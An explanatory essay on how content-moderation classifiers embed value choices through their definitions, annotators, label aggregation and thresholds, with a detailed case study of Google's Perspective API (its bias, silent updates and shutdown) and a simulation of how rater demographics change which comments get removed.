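# Whose values moderation classifiers encode, and how a few companies came to decide

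## How a moderation classifier comes to contain a value judgement

Content moderation is deciding which posts, images and accounts an online service keeps, hides or removes. A moderation classifier is a program that does part of this work by labelling or scoring content for an unwanted category, such as hate speech, threats or toxicity (a broad term for rude or hostile language). Social networks run them on users' posts, newspapers on reader comments, and OpenAI uses one as a filter for ChatGPT.

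Automated filtering began with spam filters and keyword blacklists. In 2017 Facebook still called its use of AI against extremist content "fairly recent", according to *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026), an essay for the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation. A year later Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that, of the ISIS and Al Qaida material the company removed, AI flagged 99% before any person saw it. When the pandemic cut the human workforce in 2020, platforms relied more on automation, and kept it afterwards. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to record their moderation decisions in the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*, which shows 3.8 billion decisions in a six-month period, 43% of them fully automated. The total includes decisions about shop listings as well as speech. The most commonly reported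 violation is of the platform's own terms and conditions.

People disagree about what speech is acceptable, so any program that sorts posts into acceptable and unacceptable applies a standard that some people reject. That standard depends on decisions people made long before a given post was written. *Like trainer, like bot?* (Binns, Veale and colleagues, 2017) proposed ways to measure the "normative biases" that such systems take from the people who label their examples.

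### From a definition to a set of labels

Someone at a newspaper, or at the company that supplies its software, has to decide what the moderation program should look for. Google's Perspective, a free scoring service, looks for toxicity, which Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to drive someone out of a discussion. An invented example is the comment "You people are the reason nobody wants to live here," posted under a news story about a town that will house refugees. It probably fits that definition. A rule against hate speech, meaning attacks on people for a protected characteristic such as race or religion, might well allow it, depending on who "you people" refers to.

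No fact makes one category the right one, and a difference between categories doesn't show that anyone made a mistake. Researchers in a 2024 study, *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content*, rechecked the decisions of trained policy raters and found that many comments were offensive or incendiary even though they broke none of the written rules being studied.

Next, people label examples for the program to learn from. These annotators (as distinct from human reviewers, who decide about live posts) follow guidelines, and whoever writes the guidelines chooses between two aims. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call these aims descriptive (surveying what annotators themselves believe) and prescriptive (having annotators apply one belief that the guidelines spell out). To show the difference, they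 gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 people. Members of the first group, who were asked "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?", agreed with one another 74% of the time on average. Agreement was 94% in the group given detailed criteria for hate speech, but 72.5% in the group given only a short definition, no better than in the first group.

The 94% figure shows that detailed instructions can get people to apply the same rule, but it isn't evidence that the rule is good. Still, a company has sound reasons to want prescriptive labels. It needs a model that follows its content policy (the written rules of the service), and outsiders can read and dispute a written belief.

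The form of the question also affects the labels. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) asked some participants whether an item had certain features, and others whether it broke a rule forbidding exactly those features. Logically the answers should match, but in all four settings (comments, outfits, meals and dogs) people found the features more often than violations. A classifier trained on the factual answers is therefore stricter than the people whose judgement it replaces. The effect was modest for comments, with an average gap of under eight percentage points. The two groups' answers differed significantly for 3.5% of comments, compared with 37.8% of meals.

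Whoever commissions the labels also chooses the annotators. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation, describes the usual criteria as past accuracy, speed and low disagreement with other raters. For contested speech, selecting for low disagreement can exclude people whose honest views differ from the majority's before any vote takes place. *Whose Judgments Count?* (Chen and Lee, 2026) notes that platforms often treat such staffing decisions as technical, although they affect which users get protection. One remedy is to recruit annotators from the communities targeted by abuse. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) recommends this, but concedes that it means asking people to read slurs against themselves.

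### Ten raters, one comment

Suppose ten annotators now rate the comment about "you people", eight from group A and two from group B. Two of the annotators in group A and both in group B say to remove it, so the removal share is four out of ten, or 0.4.

The developer has to turn the ten answers into a label that a model can learn from. A common method is majority vote. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, counts 48 that use it. Here the majority says keep, so the training file records "keep" and doesn't show that group B was unanimous. A model trained on such labels learns to let similar comments through. If the developer instead stores the share who said remove, the model learns to give such comments a score of about 0.4, and somebody must pick a threshold, the score above which the service treats a post as violating. The same ten answers would lead the service to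 remove the comment at a threshold of 0.3 and keep it at 0.5.

Other reasonable rules give other answers. If the two groups are weighted equally, the average of 25% and 100% is 62.5%, enough for removal at either threshold. The result can also change if each person keeps one vote but fewer people are hired. In Civil Comments, a large public collection of comments on news sites, most comments have only four raters, and Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, count a comment as toxic when at least half of its raters say so. If four people are drawn at random from the ten in the example, the chance that at least two of them want removal is 55%, but the chance that at least three do is 12%. Whether the comment is likely to be removed therefore depends on how ties are broken, a choice hardly anyone would call a moral position.

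Storing the share of annotators who objected to a comment keeps more information than storing only the majority label, but it leaves out who objected. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) built a model that predicts each annotator's vote separately and lets the operator choose a "jury", the mix of people whose predicted votes count. They asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries for classifying toxic comments. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members as juries drawn in proportion to the dataset's annotator pool would have had, and they changed 14% of the classifications.

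Training a classifier on the share of annotators who chose each label also does not make it noticeably better at disputed posts. Muhumuza and colleagues used HateXplain, a dataset of about 20,000 posts, each labelled by three annotators as "hate speech", "offensive" or "normal". Annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. A model trained on majority labels and one trained on shares both reached 69% accuracy overall, with about 80% on posts where the annotators agreed and 58% where they disagreed. On a disputed post, a prediction counted as an error may match the label chosen by the outvoted annotator.

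### Training, threshold, action

Developers train a model on the labels so that it can score comments nobody has rated. Conversation AI, the research effort behind Perspective, describes the toxicity score as a measure of how similar a comment is to ones people have called toxic. Developers choose the training examples and the type of model. The score can also depend on cues that no one intended the model to use.

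Large language models (LLMs), which are trained on very large amounts of text and can follow written instructions, pose the same danger. Yue and Vance had Claude Haiku, an LLM from Anthropic, label news comments directly. Among comments that the crowd had called non-toxic, it flagged 12% of those without a "you" and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10% of the same two groups. Nobody decided that addressing another person should count as abuse. This is a defect that could be fixed without settling any argument about values.

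A model that is given the policy itself still has to interpret it. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compared two models applying the social network Bluesky's moderation policy. When their decisions differed, the models also tended to cite different rules, and the researchers who compared the citations preferred one model's in just 51% of the disagreements.

The threshold is where the weighing of harms becomes explicit, or could. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a paper in philosophy, explains why a decision threshold carries values: it reflects how bad the decision-maker thinks each kind of mistake is. Let *p* be the probability that a post violates the policy, *a* the cost of removing an acceptable post and *b* the cost of leaving a violating one up, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Removal then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*a*, and keeping the post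 has an expected cost of *pb*. Removal is the better bet when

*p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*).

A threshold of 0.5 implies that a missed violation and a wrongful removal are equally bad. A threshold of 0.3 implies that a missed violation is about 2.3 times as bad. By default, the Coral Project's comment software rejects comments that Perspective scores above 0.8. If the score is read as a probability, this threshold implies that a wrongful rejection is four times as bad as a missed violation.

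The formula assumes, though, that *p* is the probability that something is true. In the ten-rater case, 0.4 is the share of raters who object, and since everyone has voted, there is no uncertainty left about their views. How many objectors should be enough is more a political question than a calculation of risk.

Finally, the service acts on the classifier's score. Meta (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is hate speech and a separate enforcement system that determines whether to delete it, demote it or send it to human reviewers. The same score can therefore have very different consequences. A service can also use scores to allow more speech. According to Google's *New York Times: Using AI to host better conversations*, the newspaper used Perspective to triple the number of articles on which it offers comments.

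### Counting mistakes

Once somebody has settled which posts violate the policy, counting errors is easy. Suppose a classifier goes through 1,000 comments, with these results:

| | Violates the policy | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 45 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 855 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

The false positive rate is the share of acceptable comments that the classifier flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. The false negative rate is the share of violating comments that it misses, here 30 out of 100, or 30%. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) links a high false positive rate to over-moderation, which silences legitimate speech, and a high false negative rate to under-moderation, which leaves people exposed to abuse. Lowering the threshold generally reduces the false negative rate but raises the false positive rate. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that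 are correct, is 92.5% in the table, but a program that flagged nothing would score 90%.

The table's columns record human judgements. If a different panel judged the same 1,000 comments and found 40 more violations among the 855 that the program let through, the false negative rate would rise from 30% to 50% and accuracy would fall to 88.5%, even though the program's verdicts had not changed.

### A misapplied rule and a disputed rule

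A user whose post is removed may complain that the classifier wrongly found that it broke a rule, or she may accept that it broke the rule and object to the rule itself. People often confuse these complaints, but they call for different remedies. Better training data or a better model can help when a rule is misapplied. Resolving a dispute over the rule itself requires an argument about what the service should allow and who has the standing to decide.

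An accuracy figure measures agreement with the labels or policy that somebody chose, so it is evidence only about whether a system misapplies them. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) explains that the company compares its new AI systems with its most experienced reviewers before using them, and that the rules themselves stay the same. In November 2026 the company said that the systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans and find 10 percent more violations. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta employees had told the Guardian that the systems miss nuance, especially outside English, and take down posts they should leave up. Better measurement could in principle resolve this dispute about misapplication, but it would not show whether Meta's rules are too strict or too lax.

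Even a very good score may depend on whose labels the classifier is tested against. Gordon and colleagues cite a toxicity classifier that scores 0.95 against merged labels, on a scale where 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means guessing. The score drops to 0.73 when the evaluation properly accounts for annotators outside the majority.

Not every verdict is a matter of taste. Röttger and colleagues cite a survey in eight countries in which views of sexually explicit language varied a good deal, but people everywhere saw support for mass murder as very harmful. In *Values in Machine Learning*, the philosopher Sterkenburg criticises as too hasty some general arguments that learning algorithms must contain values, but accepts that putting the algorithms into practice inevitably involves value judgements. In moderation, the choices along the chain matter most for posts people disagree about, and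 HateXplain suggests that such posts are common, at least in datasets about hate.

### Why the choices sit with a few companies

Moderation decisions are concentrated when a very large platform judges posts with its own system. Meta, for example, writes the policy, trains the models, and sets the threshold and the penalty. According to Meta's *How technology detects violations*, the company removes millions of posts and accounts a day, mostly automatically, and for most categories it finds over 90% of the content it acts on before anyone reports it. A small change to one of its definitions applies to every user of Facebook and Instagram.

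In the other form, many separate services use one supplier's classifier. Hartmann and colleagues examined five such products: two from Google (Perspective, which shuts down at the end of 2026, and a paid cloud service) and one each from OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon. Perspective and OpenAI's service were free, and Microsoft charged 40 cents per thousand requests. A newspaper that uses one of these products still sets the threshold and chooses the action, but it adopts the supplier's category, guidelines, annotators and method of merging labels, often without being able to inspect them. If many services use the same classifier, they may make the same mistakes.

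Companies have practical reasons to centralise. Human review is expensive. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports in *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员* that switching to LLM review could save Meta billions of dollars a year. The work also harms the people who do it. Hartmann and colleagues cite outsourced reviewers who earn as little as $1.80 an hour and face severe mental health problems. Meta also cites speed and the consistent application of its policies across billions of pieces of content.

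Legal duties also push platforms toward automation. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform must give users its reasons for a moderation decision, which is hard to do by hand at such volumes. Users can also challenge these decisions, and *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (European Commission, 2026) reports that platforms reversed almost 50 million of them in two years.

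## Perspective API: how Google's definition of toxicity became a standard

Newspapers, forums and researchers have used Perspective for almost ten years, and Google is about to switch it off. Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs it, began in 2010 as a think tank called Google Ideas and was renamed in 2016. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces the project to a meeting between its developers and women whom the Gamergate campaign had harassed online. The women described relentless attempts to silence them, and Jigsaw set out to solve that problem. It also cited a Pew Research Center survey in which 27% of American internet users had decided not to post something after seeing someone harassed. In this view, moderation protects free expression, because abuse drives people out of conversations they would otherwise join.

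Jigsaw opened Perspective to applicants in February 2017, when only four websites had tried it, Fortune (2017) reported. In June the New York Times launched a moderation system built on it. The newspaper had 14 moderators reading around 12,000 comments a day, so it allowed comments on only about 10% of its articles. With Perspective, it planned to raise that to 25% immediately and eventually to 80%, according to another Fortune (2017) report.

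Jigsaw (2021) announced that the service was handling 500 million requests a day by February 2021. It will shut down on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* explains that AI has advanced and that there is "now less demand for a standalone tool specific to this area". Jigsaw stopped taking new users after February 2026 and isn't helping existing ones to move. Rieder and Skop asked in 2021 what would happen if Google dropped the project.

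### Why it spread

Perspective was free and easy to use. A website sent in a comment and got back a number between 0 and 1 in about a tenth of a second, in any of 18 languages. It also came at a good time, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), because online abuse was rising and Germany passed a law in 2017 requiring platforms to remove clearly illegal content. Google's name gave the service credibility, as did its early work with the Wikimedia Foundation and the New York Times.

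Other companies then built Perspective into their own products. Coral's comment software, which includes it, served nearly 50 publishers in 12 countries, among them the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post. The Spanish newspaper El País used Perspective to warn commenters before they posted.

Perspective also spread the New York Times's taste in comments. The newspaper gave Jigsaw 16 million comments that its moderators had tagged over ten years, and Jigsaw trained a second family of models on them. These models score comments for faults such as being "incoherent" or "unsubstantial", and one predicts how likely the Times's moderators would be to reject a comment. Rieder and Skop learned from their interviews that other news outlets used the rejection score to promote high-quality discussion. A former community editor at the Times told them that most rejected comments had been tagged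 only "inflammatory", and that the staff would probably have used finer tags had they known how the tags would be used.

Perspective became the usual way to measure toxicity in research. Its scores are used in RealToxicityPrompts, a common test of how readily language models produce toxic text, and in HELM, a public ranking of models on many tests. Researchers who wanted to compare new results with older ones therefore had a reason to use Perspective too. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* describes this as a self-reinforcing process that did not depend on Perspective being the best or most valid tool. In January 2026, *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* still listed Perspective's "established credibility in academic research" among the reasons for choosing it.

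AI companies also used Perspective API, though its definition of toxicity was written for comment sections. In Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering and product at Jigsaw, named Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that had used it to evaluate their models' output and reduce harmful training data.

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, and sorted them by what the researchers did with it:

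| Use | Papers |
|---|---|
| Testing Perspective as a classifier, or comparing others with it | 83 |
| Evaluating language models | 61 |
| Measuring online discussion in social science | 50 |
| Filtering text used to train language models | 29 |
| Criticising Perspective or its use | 18 |

In 140 of the papers (those on evaluation, online discussion and filtering), researchers used the score as a measurement, so its errors carried over into their findings. Some also used the toxicity score to measure something else, such as hate speech or political incivility, without mentioning the difference. One study that Hartmann and colleagues cite compared Perspective's scores for tweets by members of the US Congress with human judgements of incivility. The best result at any threshold was an F1 of 0.33. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of uncivil tweets that are flagged,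 and a perfect score is 1. The result is poor, but part of the fault lies with researchers who chose the wrong measure, since a tweet can be uncivil without being toxic by Jigsaw's definition.

### "And" or "or"

Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is likely to make people leave a discussion. The crowd workers who labelled the training data were told to look for a comment that was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". Hartmann and colleagues point out that a comment has to meet both criteria under the public definition, but either one is enough under the labelling instructions.

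Two invented comments illustrate the difference. On a football forum, a fan answers a friend's prediction with "You absolute muppet, we'll lose by five." The comment is rude, but it won't drive anyone away. Under a news story, someone else describes an execution in courteous but graphic detail, which insults nobody but may well make readers leave. Both comments are toxic under the instructions but not under the public definition. "Somewhat likely" is also a lower bar than "likely".

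A newspaper that chose Perspective because of its public definition therefore got a broader rule than the one it had read. It is hard to tell how much broader. A careful worker could take the word "otherwise" to mean that rudeness matters because it drives people away, which would bring the two versions closer. Each worker chose a point on a scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", so the label doesn't record which criterion the worker used.

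The scores are also easy to misread. According to a copy of Jigsaw's developer documentation on the site Modsys, the training label is the share of raters who called a comment toxic. A high score therefore predicts that many readers would object, and a mildly rude comment can score higher than a veiled threat. Hartmann and colleagues add that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a set of comments in which half were toxic, a proportion found in few real comment sections.

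Suppose that in such a balanced set, where half the comments are toxic, four out of five comments with a score of 0.8 are toxic, or odds of 4 to 1. On a site where only one comment in ten is toxic, the odds before scoring are 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 1. Multiplying the two gives odds of 4 to 9, or a probability of about 31%. If a score of 0.8 meant an 80% chance of toxicity, Coral's default threshold of 0.8 would suit an editor who considers a wrongful rejection worse than a missed violation. At 31%, it suits one who considers a missed violation 2.25 times as bad as a wrongful rejection. Real scores won't fit this calculation exactly, but an editor who picks 0.8 to be cautious about removing comments may be doing the opposite.

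### Do toxic comments make people leave?

Part of the definition is a prediction about behaviour, so evidence can count against it. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues (2025), in which removing toxic content from people's social media feeds led them to spend less time there and see fewer advertisements. Other researchers found that hostility towards an opposing group was the strongest predictor of shares on Facebook and Twitter, and that toxic conversations on Twitter grew larger and deeper than others.

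The experiment is the strongest of this evidence because, in observational data, long arguments may turn toxic because they are long. But it measures total time spent, which can rise even when two people leave a discussion in disgust, if a third stays for an hour to fight. The two who left are the people Jigsaw set out to protect. The studies don't refute the idea that abuse silences people, but they count against treating "likely to make people leave" as a fixed property of a text, because the same comment drives some readers away and draws others in.

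An annotator who has to predict whether "a user" will leave a discussion must imagine a particular user. Rieder and Skop raise a related worry about the word "toxicity", which covers trolling, intent to harm and justified outrage alike. A norm of civility can protect people from humiliation, but it can also require people with good reason to be angry to sound calm before anyone will listen. Perspective scored each comment without information about who wrote it, to whom or in reply to what, so it could not distinguish these cases.

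### "I am a gay man"

Within months of the launch, outsiders found that Perspective gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements about identity. Fortune (2017) noted that September that the technology site Engadget had reported a score of 87% for "I am a gay black woman". Jigsaw slides published by Data Council show that a naively trained model gave 0.82 to "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" and 0.46 to a plain definition of the word "Muslim".

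In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Jigsaw's own researchers, Dixon, Li and colleagues, explained why early versions of a classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages had given "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high score. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of comments overall. Since roughly one comment in ten was toxic, more than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. The annotators may have labelled all of them correctly, but the training data contained too few harmless uses of the word, so the classifier learned to treat the word itself as a sign of abuse. Toxic comments also tended to be short, which put a five-word sentence at a further disadvantage.

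The researchers corrected the imbalance by adding harmless examples from Wikipedia articles. For each of the most unbalanced identity terms, they added passages until the share of toxic examples matched that of the whole collection. They did this separately for comments of different lengths and needed only 4,620 additions. Nobody had to label the passages because encyclopedia articles are rarely abusive. In a check of 1,000 passages, 99.5% were non-toxic.

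To test the result, the researchers filled sentence templates such as "I am a ___" and "I hate all ___" with 51 identity terms. They then measured the gap between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate. The sum of these gaps fell by 29% after the repair. Adding the same number of random Wikipedia passages did not reduce it, so the improvement came from the choice of examples. Performance on ordinary comments hardly changed (0.959 against 0.960, where 1 means perfect ranking).

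This was a misapplied rule, and a better training set made the error less common without changing the definition of toxicity. But the remedy relied on a list of identity terms, which covers only what its compilers think of. Rieder and Skop observe that Jigsaw's list included ethnicity, sexual orientation, age and disability but not class. A later test, AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as "toxic"*, found that the problem persisted, and other researchers found that Perspective disproportionately flagged African American English.

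Dixon and colleagues also pointed out that who is harmed by a classifier's errors depends on how a website uses the scores. If the site deletes every comment above a threshold, people who write about being gay lose their comments. If moderators instead review the highest-scoring comments first and publish those that pass, the same people may see their comments appear sooner than everyone else's.

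Jigsaw deserves credit for publishing all this. It released its code and, later, about two million comments labeled for toxicity and mentions of identity, and held a public competition to reduce the bias. Hartmann and colleagues call such openness rare among commercial providers. Conversation AI's website cautioned that failing to find a bias shows only that the method used to look for it failed, which applies to the template test too.

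### The same text, scored again

Jigsaw kept retraining Perspective. Its stated aim, VentureBeat reported, was to identify toxicity better while minimising bias. But Jigsaw did not give its models public version numbers, and told users it could not announce every change.

In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured how changes to Perspective affected published results. They used RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentences from web pages, each split into an opening (the prompt) and a continuation. Its creators had scored the sentences with Perspective by 2020 and chosen 25,000 from each quarter of the scale. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text with Perspective in February 2023, only about 5,000 sentences remained in the top quarter.

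The number of prompts counted as toxic, meaning those that scored above 0.5, fell from 21,744 to 11,676. That is a net drop of 46%, although the paper reports 49%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way.

Many of the changes were improvements. Perspective scored a sentence opening "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club" at 0.87 in 2020 and 0.01 in 2023. The score for one opening "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02. Several prompts containing obscenities that the older model had missed now scored high.

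Even if an update makes Perspective API more accurate, language models can't be fairly compared when some were scored before it and others after. The usual test has a model write 25 continuations of each prompt and records the highest toxicity score among them. In a plain-language summary of the work, Pozzobon (2023) reports that GPT-3's average of these scores on toxic prompts fell from 0.75 to 0.62, though its output had not changed. A researcher who compared a new model's score with GPT-3's published one would have credited the new model with progress that came from Google's update.

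HELM had the same problem after only about six months. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the output of all 37 models in the ranking, the share of toxic output changed for 13 of them, which led to 24 changes of rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 went from 35th place to 23rd, where first is least toxic. Its share of toxic output fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%, so the models in that part of the table were already close together. The least toxic models hardly moved. The finding therefore matters most for people who read meaning into small differences of rank, as rankings encourage them to do.

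As a precaution, Pozzobon and colleagues recommended rescoring old text whenever comparing it with new text. From January 2027 nobody will be able to do that. To preserve some Perspective scores, Hartmann and colleagues scored 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets between May and August 2026 and published the results. Researchers can use these as a fixed record, but they won't be able to get a Perspective score for anything new.

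### Labelling and grading with one tool

A second problem in research would have remained even if Jigsaw had never changed the model. When developers use Perspective both to train a chatbot and to grade it, they can't detect Perspective's errors from the grades. Suppose Perspective wrongly gives high toxicity scores to harmless sentences about gay life. If a developer uses those scores to decide which text a chatbot should learn from and which it should avoid, the chatbot learns to avoid the subject. When the developer then grades the chatbot's output with Perspective, the chatbot does very well, partly because it avoids a harmless subject, and a rival that discusses the subject normally does worse.

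Hartmann and colleagues argue that researchers across much of the field used Perspective's scores as training labels, tested the resulting models on benchmarks that Perspective had also labelled, and treated agreement with those labels as success. Google and DeepMind reported using Perspective to filter training text for language models, and many standard tests of such models also rely on it.

The argument is logically sound, but nobody knows how large the effect is. Hartmann and colleagues base the argument on how the studies were designed and say they have not measured the effect. Some of the harm also came from researchers ignoring Jigsaw's documentation, which told those filtering data to use a threshold of 0.9 or 0.95 because lower ones "increase the potential for bias". Human graders would avoid the circularity, as would a second classifier trained on different labels, provided it didn't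 share the first one's mistakes.

### What can be said for Perspective

Critics should judge Perspective against the available alternatives. Tonneau and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers on a sample of posts representing one day on Twitter. Hateful posts are rare in this sample, which makes it harder than the usual test sets. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective did very badly at finding hate speech, but it still did better than the academic models. A website that had chosen a university's classifier instead would probably have made more mistakes.

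On the Conversation AI website, Jigsaw also advised against automated moderation because "the models make too many errors". It suggested using scores to help moderators choose what to review, or to show authors how a comment might come across. This advice was sensible, since AlgorithmWatch found that replacing the "d" in "Your comment is stupid and wrong" with an identical-looking Roman numeral lowered its toxicity score to 24%. The New York Times ran its own test for bias and told its moderators about the results.

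The warning is only a partial defence, though. Jigsaw left each client to decide how to act on a score, and some let low-scoring comments through without human review. The warning also has little bearing on research, where a program typically scores thousands of outputs and nobody reads most of them.

The best reply to the criticism is that Perspective was open to scrutiny. Jigsaw published model descriptions, training data and studies of Perspective's bias, and outsiders could test any sentence on it for free. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that its failures are unusually well documented for this reason, and that the amount of criticism doesn't show it was worse than tools nobody can inspect. On commercial grounds, it would be hard to fault a company for concluding that disclosure brings bad publicity.

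Jigsaw was only partly open about Perspective, however. Rieder and Skop found that the makeup of the main training set was never fully clear, that Jigsaw had published a detailed model description only for English toxicity, and that it communicated less over time. Hartmann and colleagues add that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit the documentation didn't mention. Outsiders can measure a bias such as the one against African American English, but they can't find out whether it came from the annotators, their instructions or the choice of comments, because Jigsaw never described its annotators.

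### Where its users are going

Forums and publishers have several replacements, but most of them make the user dependent on another company. On the support forum of Discourse, which makes software for online communities, people who asked about Perspective's closure were told to use a general LLM with automated rules. One of them had found Gemini Flash 2.0 inadequate and was told to try the current version. Gemini is also a Google product, so a forum that switches to it still depends on Google.

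Commercial vendors are competing for the rest. Moderation API offers free help with migration and tells customers to reuse their existing thresholds, since both services return scores from 0 to 1. But the scores come from different models and different labels, so 0.8 on one may not mean the same as 0.8 on the other. The vendor also offers to check its scores against a customer's past data, which would show whether the old thresholds still work.

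OpenAI's moderation service is free, as Perspective was, and has the same drawbacks. Its thirteen categories are fixed, and users call it by a name that always points to the latest model, so OpenAI can change the model they are using. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, doesn't depend on a company's server. But its developers trained it on data from Jigsaw's public competitions, so it still applies Jigsaw's idea of toxicity now that Jigsaw has left. It covers seven languages, and its documentation warns that it tends to score swearing as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent.

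Guard models, which are LLMs that judge content against a safety policy, let the user write the definition. A newspaper could then use "and" where the definition used by Jigsaw's annotators had "or". How the model interprets those words would still depend on whoever trained it, and Hartmann and colleagues note that people track changes to prompts no better than Jigsaw tracked changes to Perspective. They judge that no available classifier both lets users stay on a fixed version and states clearly what it measures and where it stops being valid.

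They want universities and professional bodies to build one that no single company controls, with money from several sources, but they admit that there is not yet a lasting way to fund it. In the meantime, they have asked Jigsaw to release its models for each language and its annotation guidelines, or to hand the project to a group that can maintain it, as Meta did in 2022 when it transferred Dynabench, a platform for testing AI models, to the non-profit MLCommons. Jigsaw mentions no plan to do either in its closure notice.

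## Whose labels count: a simulation with 16,221 raters

Because Jigsaw never described the people who labelled Perspective's training data, outsiders can't tell how different the scores would have been with other annotators. Chen and Lee studied a general form of that question by simulating which comments would stay up if people of different backgrounds made the decisions. They used a survey in which thousands of Americans had judged online comments and described themselves.

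Kumar, Kelley and colleagues had run the survey for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They paid 17,280 people a dollar each to rate at least 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit and the message board 4chan. Five people rated each of 107,620 comments on a scale from 0 ("not at all toxic") to 4 ("extremely toxic"). The raters also chose whether each comment "should be allowed" or "should be removed", or whether that depended on the context.

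Only 15% of the comments got the same toxicity rating from all five of their raters. People probably disagree less about ordinary posts, because Kumar and colleagues deliberately chose contested material. In a pilot, they found the least agreement on comments with Perspective scores between 0.5 and 0.8, so they took half of the collection from that range.

Some groups of raters were more likely than others to call comments toxic. Other things being equal, the odds of calling a random comment at least moderately toxic were 1.84 times as high for people who considered religion very important as for those who considered it unimportant. The ratio was 1.64 for LGBTQ+ people compared with everyone else, 1.48 for people who had been targets of toxic content, 1.33 for parents, and 1.13 for racial and ethnic minorities. Men and women didn't differ significantly.

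### Who wants more removed

Chen and Lee kept 102,463 comments and 16,221 respondents who had given the required personal details. They left out nonbinary respondents, about 1% of the sample, because there were too few to simulate. They counted a judgement as a vote for removal only if the respondent chose "should be removed", which happened in 15% of about 500,000 judgements.

Chen and Lee then compared how different groups judged the same comment, allowing for age, education and politics. The estimated probability of voting to remove it was 0.30 for men and 0.33 for women. It was 0.33 for lesbian, gay and bisexual respondents and 0.31 for others. For Hispanic respondents it was 0.33, for Black respondents 0.35 and for Asian respondents 0.39, all higher than for white respondents.

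These figures are well above 15% because the method can only use comments on which respondents split, fewer than half of the total, so they don't mean that men want to remove 30% of what they read. The figures for race also seem to contain a mistake. In the regression behind them, Black respondents have the largest coefficient (0.465, against 0.289 for Asian respondents), which implies a probability of nearly 0.40 for Black respondents and about 0.35 for Asian respondents. Chen and Lee may have switched the two labels.

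Women rated the same comments very slightly less toxic than men did but voted to remove more of them, so wanting a comment removed is different from finding it toxic.

### A pool of twenty

In each run of the simulation, the program draws 20 respondents to match a chosen mix, such as 90% men, while keeping other traits close to their shares in the US population. It collects the roughly 600 comments that these people rated. For each comment, it picks one of the 20 who rated it, and that person's recorded answer determines whether the comment is removed. It then averages the toxicity ratings that a group, such as all the women in the survey, gave to the remaining comments. The group's "toxicity reduction" is the percentage by which this average is lower than the average before removal. Chen and Lee use this as their measure of protection, and they ran the program 2,000 times for each mix.

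Suppose women rate four comments 4, 2, 1 and 1, an average of 2. If the pool removes the first comment, the average of the rest is 1.33, so women's toxicity reduction is 33%. If it removes a comment rated 1 instead, the average rises to 2.33 and the reduction is negative. The reduction therefore depends on whether the pool removes the comments that women find worst.

As the pool went from 10% to 90% male, the reduction in toxicity for women fell from 22.5% to 12%, while men saw their largest reductions when men dominated the pool. The reduction for Black users reached nearly 30% when most of the pool was Black, but they had the smallest reduction in almost every other mix. When nearly all of the pool was non-LGB, the reduction was 10% for LGB users and 18% for others. The two reductions were equal only when about 40% of the pool was LGB. In the general-population survey that Chen and Lee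 used for comparison, 6% of people are LGB.

Parity required a larger share of the pool when a majority of five people decided each comment. LGB users then needed about 70% of the pool, and Black users needed about 60% to match white users. Majority voting tends to reduce a minority's influence. If 40% of the pool is LGB, a random panel of five has an LGB majority 32% of the time, compared with 84% if the share is 70%. If the share is 6%, only about one panel in 500 has an LGB majority.

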